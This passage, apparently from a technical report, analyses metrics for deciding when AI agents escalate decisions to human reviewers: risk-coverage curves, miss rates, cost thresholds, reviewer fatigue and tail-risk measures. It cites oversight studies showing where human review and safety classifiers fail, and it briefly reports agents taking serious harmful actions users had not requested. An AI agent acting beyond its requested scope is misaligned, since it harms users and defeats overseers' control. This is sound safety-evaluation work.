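Sample size is another source of error. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) worked out what AURC would be with unlimited data. Each loss gets a weight of −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of cases with equal or lower confidence. The weight is zero for the least confident case, 0.69 for the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it rises without limit. The usual AURC calculation is biased because it must estimate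 these weights from the sample, and the estimates are least accurate for the most confident cases. The total error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln *n*/*n*), where *n* is the sample size. In tests on images and product reviews, larger samples did bring the estimate closer to the unlimited-data value.

That result is less reassuring for critical decisions, because part of the error bound grows with the square root of the average squared loss. Relative to the average loss, this part is about 14 times larger when one decision in 1,000 carries a loss than when one in five does. Zhou and colleagues leave imbalanced data to future work.

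The calculations also assume that cases are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies a judge that decides automatically whether an agent's run succeeded and leaves uncertain runs to people. Standard methods can guarantee a maximum error rate among the automatic verdicts, but the guarantee becomes too optimistic when the test includes several attempts at the same task. The paper addresses this by resampling whole tasks, much as Ji and colleagues resampled whole requests.

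### Thresholds nobody would use

An organisation that can review at most 5% of decisions operates only between 95% and 100% coverage. AURC and AUGRC average over the whole curve, so 95% of the coverage range they include is irrelevant to that organisation. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that some uses require a specific range of coverages or a single operating point, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC that excludes irrelevant ranges.

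A partial area is meaningful only if the report states its coverage range. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a study that did not state one. The original study gave the same AURC, 0.311, for a yes-or-no warning flag and for a count of the same warning signs. Over the full curve, the two AURCs should generally have differed, because the count also orders cases that the flag leaves tied. The reproduction had to calculate every area twice, once over the full curve and once up to 73.7% coverage. The paper also warns against comparing AURC across models or datasets with different error rates, because the error rate limits the AURC.

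Evaluations of language models now often add results at particular settings. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, reports the selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage alongside the AURC. These settings may be practical for a research assistant, but in the invented example they would require 20,000 and 10,000 reviews. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) starts instead from the error rate a user is willing to accept. It sets a threshold for each of several target error rates and reports the average gap between the target and the error rate on the test set.

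A target for selective risk can also come with a statistical guarantee. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for this to software that identifies molecules from laboratory measurements. The paper calls selective risk the miss rate among accepted predictions, which is closer to what this report calls a residual miss rate.

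When critical decisions are rare, a policy can meet such a guarantee without catching any of them. In the invented example, a policy that never escalates would miss all 100 critical decisions and still meet a 1% limit on the residual miss rate. The guarantee is useful only if the limit is far below the share of critical decisions.

### How far severity weights help

The evaluator in the ten-case example could weight errors by severity instead of counting each as one. Franc and colleagues define the curve for any loss, and Traub and colleagues include the same flexibility in their requirements for a good metric. If the critical error has a loss of 100 and the ordinary error a loss of 1, then with seven decisions accepted, the selective risk is 0.14 for List 1 and 14.3 for List 2. The AURC also differs, at 2.3 for List 1 and 19.3 for List 2. Severity weights therefore solve the problem of equal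 counting, as long as someone can set them.

Moderate weights may not be enough when critical decisions are rare. Suppose the agent in the invented example makes 5,000 ordinary errors and would also get all 100 critical decisions wrong. With a weight of 9 for each critical error, a policy that caught all 100 would reduce the loss by 900 and look worse than one that caught 1,000 ordinary errors and no critical ones, which would reduce it by 1,000. With a weight of 1,000, the critical errors would make up 95% of the total loss, but the curve would depend almost entirely on 100 cases out of 100,000, and a few wrong labels among them could change it substantially.

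Weighting errors by severity also doesn't change the order in which a confidence-based policy escalates decisions, and a confidence score doesn't account for harm. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of choosing a poor file name, with a loss of 1, and a 1% chance of sending a payment to the wrong account, with a loss of 1,000. The expected losses are 0.2 and 10, but the policy would escalate the file name first. Severity weights would show the resulting loss on the curve, but the payment would still go through.

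*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested harm weights on models that answer questions about medical images. A language model sorted the question types into three levels of potential harm, and the researchers reviewed the result. They measured how much of the weighted workload the model could handle within a given weighted error rate, using equal weights, weights of 1, 2 and 4, and weights of 1, 3 and 9. On one dataset, at an allowed error rate of 20%, the steepest weights roughly halved that share for every confidence score. On another, the share rose slightly. The ranking of the scores hardly changed on either dataset, as one would expect if none of them contained much information about harm. The weights therefore changed the estimate of how much work could be safely automated, but gave little reason to choose a different score. This result might not hold for larger differences in harm, such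 as that between a poor file name and a lost payment.

To fix the order, the policy has to rank decisions by expected loss, as Franc and colleagues' rule does. Ranking by the probability of being right gives the same order when all errors cause the same loss. They did in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, but they don't for an agent that can both rename files and move money. One way to get a better score is to train a model to predict the loss of each decision directly. If the model is trained to minimize average squared error, its prediction approaches the expected loss given enough data. But when critical errors are rare, the model has few examples of them to learn from.

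Jürgens and colleagues also found that which uncertainty score works better depends on the goal. Their software first predicts a molecule's chemical features, then searches a database for the best match. Uncertainty about the match better indicated whether the software had found the right molecule, while uncertainty about the features better indicated how similar the predicted features were to the true ones. Evaluators can also test directly whether a score rises with the severity of errors. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), on language models that mark students' work, uses a concordance index, which is higher when more uncertain grades tend to have larger errors.

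If an organisation wants a person to see every critical decision, even those the agent would get right, the best score is the probability that a decision is critical. The agent's confidence in its own answer is then useful only to the extent that it helps predict whether the decision is critical.

### Plotting the miss rate against the escalation rate

A more direct plot has the escalation rate on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical one. The miss rate starts at 100%, when the policy escalates nothing, and falls to zero when it escalates everything. Random selection gives a straight line between these points. In the invented example, a perfect score would reach zero misses at an escalation rate of 0.1%. Policy A escalates 0.5% of decisions and misses 80% of the critical ones, while Policy B escalates 2% and misses 5%.

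This plot can be derived from the generalized risk. If the loss is one for each critical decision that goes ahead unreviewed and zero otherwise, the generalized risk is the number of misses divided by the number of all decisions. Dividing that by the share of decisions that are critical gives the miss rate, and reading the coverage axis from right to left gives the escalation rate. Without that division, the figures would look as small as the residual miss rate does, because critical decisions are rare.

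The area under this plot is the average miss rate over all escalation rates. It also equals the average position of a critical decision in a queue with the policy's first choices for escalation at the front. By Traub and colleagues' formula, the area is very close to one minus the AUROC when critical decisions are rare. The AUROC here measures how well the score separates critical decisions from the rest. The area still includes thresholds nobody would use, which can reverse a comparison between policies.

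For example, two scores might rank the same 100,000 decisions, 100 of which are critical. Score C spreads 90 of the critical decisions evenly through the first 1% of the queue and puts the other ten at the very end. Score D spreads all 100 evenly between the 5% and 15% marks.

| Escalation rate | Reviews | Miss rate, Score C | Miss rate, Score D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 55% | 100% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10% | 100% |
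| 2% | 2,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 15% | 15,000 | 10% | 0% |

Score C is better at every escalation rate below 14%. Yet the area under the plot is slightly better for Score D (0.100, against 0.105 for Score C), even though Score D catches nothing in the first 5,000 reviews. AURC, with the same loss of one per miss, is better for Score D by a factor of nearly ten, because the ten critical decisions at the end of the queue have the highest confidence. An organisation that can carry out 2,000 reviews should choose Score C, while one that can carry out 15,000 and cannot tolerate any miss should choose Score D. Evaluators should therefore publish the curve over the range of feasible escalation rates and leave the choice of a point on it to whoever knows how to weigh reviews against misses.

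Agent researchers already report similar pairs of figures. In *R2V Agent* (2026), a small model hands risky steps to a larger one, and the paper reports both the success rate and the share of steps handed over. A success rate, like accuracy, can stay high despite a rare but disastrous mistake. Calculating a miss rate for the same system would require labels showing which steps were critical, including those the small model handled alone.

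The miss-rate plot ignores ordinary errors, which may be numerous enough to matter, so it should be shown with a risk–coverage curve, not replace it. It also counts all misses above the severity threshold equally. If deleting a test database and deleting the only copy of a customer's records both exceed that threshold, they move the curve by the same amount. Tail metrics such as conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen percentage of cases with the largest losses, account for how severe each loss is.

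## Escalation rates, review budgets and reviewer errors

The miss-rate plot shows how a policy performs at every escalation rate, but an organisation has to choose one. The choice depends on how many decisions people have time to review, how expensive each review is, and how much harm a mistake does. It also depends on how often reviewers stop the dangerous actions sent to them, which evaluators often assume instead of measuring. One evaluation described below assumes that people resolve 90% of the cases they receive, but the testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

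### Fixing the budget or fixing the miss rate

Evaluators can fix the escalation rate and compare miss rates, which suits an organisation with a set number of reviewers. They can also fix the highest acceptable miss rate and compare escalation rates, which suits an organisation that must meet a safety requirement and will hire as many reviewers as it takes. These comparisons can favour different policies. Scores C and D from the previous section need the following escalation rates:

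| Highest acceptable miss rate | Score C | Score D | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 14% | 90% |
| 5% | 99.995% | 14.5% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% | 15% | 100% |

Keeping the miss rate at 10% takes one-fourteenth as many reviews with Score C as with Score D. But keeping it at 5% takes more reviews with Score C than with random selection, because Score C puts ten of the critical decisions at the very end of the queue.

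Any policy should do at least as well as random selection at the same escalation rate. Policy B closes about 95% of the gap between random selection and a perfect score, while Policy A closes only about 20%. Random selection also sets an upper limit on how many extra reviews a lower miss rate should require. To cut Policy B's misses from five to one, an organisation could escalate a random 80% of the remaining 98,000 decisions, which would take 78,400 more reviews, though a better score should require far fewer.

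The other baseline is to escalate everything. Compared with Policy B, it avoids five misses and adds 97,995 false escalations. Even with perfect reviewers, it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 19,600 times as harmful as a false escalation.

Escalating everything compares better with other policies when dangerous actions are common. *Oversight Has a Capacity* scored 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult, and classed 83 as needing either approval or a block. It set the penalty for an unnecessary escalation at 1, for letting through an action that needed approval at 5, and for letting through a forbidden one at 50. With Claude Haiku as the scorer, escalating everything had the lowest total penalty. In the invented example, where only one decision in 1,000 is critical, escalating everything would have the highest total even with a penalty of 50 per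 miss, at 99,900 compared with 5,000 for never escalating and 2,155 for Policy B.

### When acting is cheaper than asking

The cost threshold from the first section turns these comparisons into a rule for single decisions. An agent should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − *e*/*w*, where *e* is the cost of a review and *w* the cost of a wrong action.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost. If the agent acts whenever its confidence is at least *t*, raising *t* slightly sends the decisions with confidence close to *t* to a reviewer. Each of them then costs *e* instead of an expected (1 − *t*)*w*. This saves money when (1 − *t*)*w* is greater than *e* and loses money when it is smaller, so the total cost is lowest where the two are equal, at *t* = 1 − *e*/*w*. The proof assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate and that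 an escalated decision costs only the reviewer's time, which implies that reviewers never make mistakes.

| Cost of an error ÷ cost of a review | Lowest confidence at which to act |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.999% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use one cost ratio at a time, but the same reasoning works when *w* differs between actions, so that each action has its own threshold. In the previous section's example, a poor file name has a loss of 1 and a misdirected payment a loss of 1,000. If a review costs 1, the threshold is zero for the file name and 99.9% for the payment, so the agent should choose the name itself and escalate the payment. A single threshold of 95% would get both wrong, because the agent is 80% confident about the file name and would escalate it, but is 99% confident about the payment and would let it through.

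High thresholds also require very accurate confidence estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if an agent overstates its probability of being right by a fixed amount, its effective threshold falls by the same amount. At a cost ratio of 4, overstating by one percentage point lowers the effective threshold from 75% to 74%. A decision at 74% has an expected error cost of 1.04 reviews, only 0.04 more than escalating it. At a ratio of 1,000, the same overstatement lowers the effective threshold from 99.9% to 98.9%, where the expected error cost is 11 reviews, ten more than escalating. An agent that states its confidence in whole percentages also can't distinguish 99.8% from 99.95%, which fall on opposite sides of the 99.9% threshold. For the most harmful actions, a list of actions that always go to a person may be more reliable than a threshold.

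If the number of reviewers is fixed, a review costs more than the reviewer's wages, because reviewing one decision can leave no time to review another. Suppose the rule selects 5,000 decisions but the staff can review only 2,000. The organisation should escalate the 2,000 with the highest expected loss, which is equivalent to raising *e* until only 2,000 qualify. If that value of *e* is far above the wages for one review, hiring more reviewers would pay for itself.

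### The thresholds that language models use by default

An agent that decides when to escalate has a threshold even if no one has set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The tasks involved offensive comments and films, as well as the hotel and loan decisions described earlier. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple rule for that kind of case, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved.

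All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and called the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% the model's implicit threshold. The last column below gives the cost ratio for which that threshold would be correct.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
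| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

GPT-5-mini tended to act even when the stated accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance on these two-way choices. A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line predicts mostly escalation even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than GPT-5-nano. The values are rough because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as stated accuracy rose, so a straight line fits them poorly. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the prompts did not specify how to weigh errors against escalations.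 But switching models could greatly change an organisation's escalation rate even if the instructions stayed the same.

The researchers then removed the sentence about accuracy and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy was 75 to 80%. Averages can hide large errors that cancel out. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one offensive-comment condition.

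Stating the costs helped little on its own. With a cost ratio of 4, Qwen3.5-9B chose the lower-cost option 62.0% of the time by default, 63.9% when the prompt gave the ratio, 61.9% when the model could reason at length first, and 78.8% with both. Further training on worked examples of the cost calculation raised this to almost 100%, including on the film task, which was not part of the training.

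That last result depends on the sentence about accuracy. Without it, the trained model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84% across all cost ratios and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of 4. Training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to recognise when its own answer was likely to be wrong. Recognising likely errors is the harder part of the problem, because a working agent rarely receives a reliable accuracy figure for each decision. The training ratios also stopped at 50, well below the ratio for an action that could destroy a production database.

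### Choosing a policy on some cases and testing it on others

*READY or Not*, from the AI company Scale AI, starts from a target for the whole system of agent and reviewers and looks for the cheapest policy that meets it. Its test case is a clinical audit. An agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and states its confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold go to a clinician. The reliability of the combined system is

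*R* = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *a*ₕ

where *c* is coverage, *a* is the share of unreviewed answers that are correct, and *a*ₕ is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. With a constant price per review, the cheapest policy that reaches the target is the one with the fewest reviews.

When a threshold is chosen because it did well on a set of cases, some of that success is luck. The researchers therefore split 750 cases at random into two halves. On the first half, they looked for the threshold that gave the lowest review rate while keeping estimated reliability at least five percentage points above the target. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the second half, where a policy passed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. Across the targets they tried, 95% of policies passed with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

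The table shows four of the 16 systems, with a target of 76%. The accuracy column comes from the first half of the cases, and the other columns come from the second half. The last column gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which the policy would still pass.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
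| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | fails at any rate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, and its AURC was also better. To reach 81%, the target plus the margin, random selection would have had to send about 48% of GPT-5.4's cases and 49% of Sonnet's to review, by the formula above. Selecting cases by stated confidence therefore reduced review by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about 19 for Sonnet.

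A review rate at a single target can still mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence ranked its errors better, but Qwen needed a 61.9% review rate, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen repeated a limited set of confidence values, so its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and no threshold short of full review reached the target plus the margin. It passed only as an always-escalate policy, so its result gives no information about the agent.

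No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Instead, the researchers assumed a reviewer success rate, *a*ₕ, of 90% for every system and threshold. Gemini's 90.0% is this assumed value, so it has no measurement uncertainty. They acknowledge that the real rate may vary with the policy, since escalating fewer cases may leave reviewers with harder ones. The last column of their table is a sensible response because it gives an organisation a figure to check against its own reviewers' success rate.

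The 76% target is also an average over all cases, so it does not limit how many critical cases can fail. If ten of the 375 cases were critical, all ten could be among the roughly 90 failures the target allows. The framework permits an additional limit on severe losses, but the audit did not apply one. To find a miss rate, the evaluators would have to label the critical cases and count how many ended wrongly.

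### From escalated to stopped

That count has to include what reviewers do. If a policy escalates a share *r* of the critical actions and reviewers stop a share *h* of the ones they see, then the share of critical actions stopped is *r* · *h* and the end-to-end miss rate is 1 − *r* · *h*. The formula applies only to critical actions that would cause harm if they went ahead, because letting through a critical decision that the agent would have handled correctly is not an error.

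Here *h* should include only rejections that prevent the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which the agent can proceed even after a person records a rejection.

| Policy | Critical actions escalated | End-to-end miss rate, *h* = 90% | *h* = 50% | *h* = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20% | 82% | 90% | 97.3% |
| Policy B | 95% | 14.5% | 52.5% | 87.1% |
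| Escalate everything | 100% | 10% | 50% | 86.4% |

If reviewers stop 90% of the critical actions they review, Policy B's miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, and reviewer errors account for about two-thirds of the failures. If they stop 13.6%, Policy B and escalating everything are almost equally bad, so improving the policy would hardly help.

The table keeps *h* constant down each column, but reviewers who see 100,000 decisions are unlikely to be as careful as reviewers who see 2,000. Escalating more critical actions lowers the end-to-end miss rate only if *r* rises by a larger factor than *h* falls. Suppose Policy B's reviewers stop 90% of the critical actions they see. Escalating everything would then be safer only if reviewers still stopped more than 85.5% while reviewing 50 times as many decisions. If a looser threshold instead escalated 10% of decisions, up from 2%, and raised *r* from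 95% to 98%, a fall in *h* from 90% to 87% would cancel the gain.

### What happens to reviewers under load

*Oversight Has a Capacity* calculates this trade-off for an imagined reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, the chance of a correct review falls by two percentage points with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. If *C* is 50, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 90th case.

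| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest rates are high because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so they don't show which rate would be safest where one decision in 1,000 is critical. According to the paper, the best rate is below 100% because the model assumes that reviewers' performance declines as their load increases. The modelled reviewer never recovers, although a real one could take a break or hand over to a colleague. An organisation could use the calculation to choose an escalation rate if it knew how load affected its reviewers' performance, but it would need studies of people to find that out.

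In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people as they reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between each person's first and last tenth of reviews. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell between January and June 2025, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

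Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but better code would produce much the same pattern. The agents received updates during the study, and reviewers have less to comment on when code has fewer faults. The researchers tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date and found that approval was linked to experience. That test is weak, because experience and date increase together and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. The study also has no measure of code quality, so its approval rates can't show how often reviewers stop bad code.

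The Anthropic study of 1,053 testers solves that problem, because the company knew that the planted command was dangerous. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937. It reports that only the classifier stopped 800 commands and only people stopped six. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
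|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would raise the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two made mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught only six. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so an overall figure for *h* may overstate how much reviewers help when an automated check fails.

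Refusals fell from about 17% to about 5% during a session, which fits the fatigue explanation, although testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. The artificial setting may account for part of those early approvals, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Anthropic's commercial interest in the result is another reason for caution.

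The study's setup resembles an always-escalate policy, in which people see a long run of routine requests and one dangerous one. The study did not test people who see only the requests that a good policy selects. About one in 21 of Policy B's escalations is critical, compared with one in 1,000 when every request goes to a person, and reviewers who regularly find real problems may check more carefully. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which Anthropic measured separately.

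In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that the kind of request matters. Many rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted, so the 39% isn't a catch rate, but it does show that the same users don't approve everything automatically. One plan that covers 20 commands may get more attention than 20 separate prompts.

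Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the difference may not be due to the mode. The figures also can't be used as miss rates, because they leave out the dangerous actions that each mode stopped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

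Weak reviewers also lower the cost threshold. If a reviewer stops only a share *h* of wrong actions, an escalation saves *h*(1 − *p*)*w* on average, where *p* is the probability that the agent is right and *w* is the cost of a wrong action. If an escalation costs *e*, the agent should act when *p* is at least 1 − *e*/(*hw*). With an *h* of 13.6% and a cost ratio *w*/*e* of 1,000, the threshold falls from 99.9% to about 99.3%. At a ratio of 4 it falls below zero, so the agent should never escalate. For the costliest errors, even a poor reviewer is worth using if no better one is available.

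### Which escalations people resolve well

Reviewers may also do much better on some kinds of case than others. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied customer service at Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's online marketplace. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 service workers either to supervise an AI agent on standard enquiries while handling their other chats, or to handle every chat themselves. The agent handled 11,069 of the experiment's 680,676 chats.

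A monitoring algorithm escalated a chat when the enquiry was beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative. The researchers matched each of the agent's chats with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

| Type of chat | Number | Duration | Repeat contacts within a week | Customer rating (out of 5) |
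|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

(The durations here are converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients, which it reads directly as percentages.)

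Workers resolved technical escalations about as well as if they had handled the chat from the start, though more slowly. Emotional escalations went badly. They tended to arrive late in the conversation, and workers sent about 11% fewer messages after them than after technical ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because the chat already seemed lost. Supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, and their customers' ratings fell by less.

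The random assignment supports the comparison between the two groups of workers, but not the comparison between types of escalation. A chat counts as emotional only because the customer became frustrated, and the customer in the matched chat may have been calm. Part of the gap in ratings would therefore exist however well the worker responded. One of the researchers works for Alibaba. The stakes of a poor service rating are also much lower than those of a critical decision.

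Chats without an escalation also received lower ratings, even though customers were no more likely to make contact again. The researchers attribute this to the agent's manner. The ratings may also be lower because the algorithm failed to escalate some chats with dissatisfied customers. Those chats would count as misses if the policy were meant to catch dissatisfaction.

In the experiment, workers who supervised the agent also received ratings 0.09 points higher on the chats they still handled alone, and they switched away from those chats less often. A simple price per review would omit this benefit. Unnecessary escalations take time from other work, so *e* should include the damage to that work as well as the reviewer's pay.

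If reviewers do better on some kinds of case, evaluators should measure *r* and *h* for each kind. Suppose the 100 critical decisions in the invented example include 60 of an easier kind, which reviewers stop 90% of the time when escalated, and 40 of a harder kind, which they stop 50% of the time. If Policy B escalates 95% of each kind, reviewers stop about 70 decisions and the end-to-end miss rate is about 30%. Escalating the remaining two decisions of the harder kind would stop one more on average. Raising the reviewers' stop rate on that kind from 50% to 70%, perhaps by escalating earlier or giving them better evidence, would stop between seven and eight more without adding any reviews.

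## Metrics that weigh the worst outcomes

A miss rate of 5% can mean five misdirected invoices or five destroyed databases, so several metrics take the size of each loss into account. In the formulas below, each critical decision *i* has a severity weight *w*ᵢ, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the policy missed it and 0 if not. *L* is the loss from a decision that went ahead without review. The level α sets where the tail begins, so α = 99% puts the worst 1% of decisions in the tail.

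| Metric | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted miss rate | Σ*w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ | Share of the total severity that the policy missed |
| Top-band miss rate | Misses in the worst band ÷ critical decisions in that band | Share of the most harmful decisions that the policy missed |
| Exceedance probability | P(*L* > ℓ) | How often a loss is above a limit ℓ |
| Value at risk (VaR) | Smallest ℓ with P(*L* ≤ ℓ) ≥ α | The loss at the edge of the tail |
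| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Minimum over η of η + E[max(*L* − η, 0)] ÷ (1 − α) | The mean loss inside the tail |

The severity-weighted and top-band miss rates are shares of the critical decisions, so they don't shrink when critical decisions are rare. Exceedance probability, VaR and CVaR describe a whole stream of decisions, most of which have no loss.

### Weighting misses by severity

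Suppose the 100 critical decisions in the invented example fall into three bands. Policy B escalates 2,000 decisions and misses five critical ones, as before. Policy E prioritizes the most harmful actions, escalates 2,500 decisions and misses 12 critical ones.

| Band | Critical decisions | Policy B misses | Policy E misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 80 | 3 | 12 |
| Severe | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 1 | 0 |

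Which policy has the lower weighted miss rate depends on the weights.

| Weights (serious, severe, catastrophic) | Policy B | Policy E |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 1, 8, 24 | 10.9% | 3.8% |
| Catastrophic band only | 20% | 0% |

Published benchmarks use both unequal sets of weights. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on the security of code written by language models, gives medium, high and critical cases weights of 1, 2 and 4. The medical benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (2025) weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Swapping one set for the other reverses the ranking of Policies B and E.

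Weights can also make almost no difference. The weighted miss rate can be at most the plain rate multiplied by the ratio of the highest weight to the average weight. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark of 150 items on building rules gives life-safety items a weight of 3, compliance items 2 and general items 1. The average weight is 2.57, so weighting could raise the error rate by at most 17%. The actual increase was about 4%, and in 87 of the 95 runs with full records, errors were statistically consistent with an even spread across the levels.

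The top-band miss rate needs no weights, which makes it easier to defend, but it can be calculated from very few cases. With five catastrophic decisions, each miss raises the rate by 20 percentage points.

### One large loss or a hundred small ones

Suppose two other policies each leave 10,000 decisions unreviewed. Policy C has 100 misses with a loss of 1 each, while Policy D has one miss with a loss of 100. All their other decisions have a loss of zero. (These policies are unrelated to Scores C and D above.)

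| Metric | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a loss above 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Probability of a loss above 10 | 0% | 0.01% |
| VaR at 99% | 0 | 0 |
| VaR at 99.9% | 1 | 0 |
| VaR at 99.99% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 1 | 100 |

The mean loss is the same for both policies. The probability of any loss, which here equals the residual miss rate, makes Policy D look 100 times safer. The probability of a loss above 10 reverses the ranking, because only Policy D has a loss that large. Exceedance probability suits an organisation that can name a loss it could not absorb. Regulators in other fields already set targets in this form. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But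 the metric ignores how far a loss exceeds the limit, so with a limit of 10 it treats a loss of 11 and a loss of 11 million alike.

VaR performs worst here. Policy D's VaR is zero at every level in the table because 99.99% of its decisions have no loss, and it would still be zero even if the one catastrophe were a million times larger. In the original example of 100,000 decisions, even the policy that never escalates has a 99% VaR of zero, because only 0.1% of its decisions are critical.

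CVaR is the average loss in the tail, not the loss at its edge. If the tail is the worst 1% of 10,000 decisions, it contains 100 decisions. For Policy C these are its 100 misses, with an average loss of 1. For Policy D they are one loss of 100 and 99 zeros, which also average 1. Narrowing the tail to ten decisions raises Policy D's CVaR to 10, and a tail of one decision raises it to 100. Policy C's CVaR stays at 1 in both cases.

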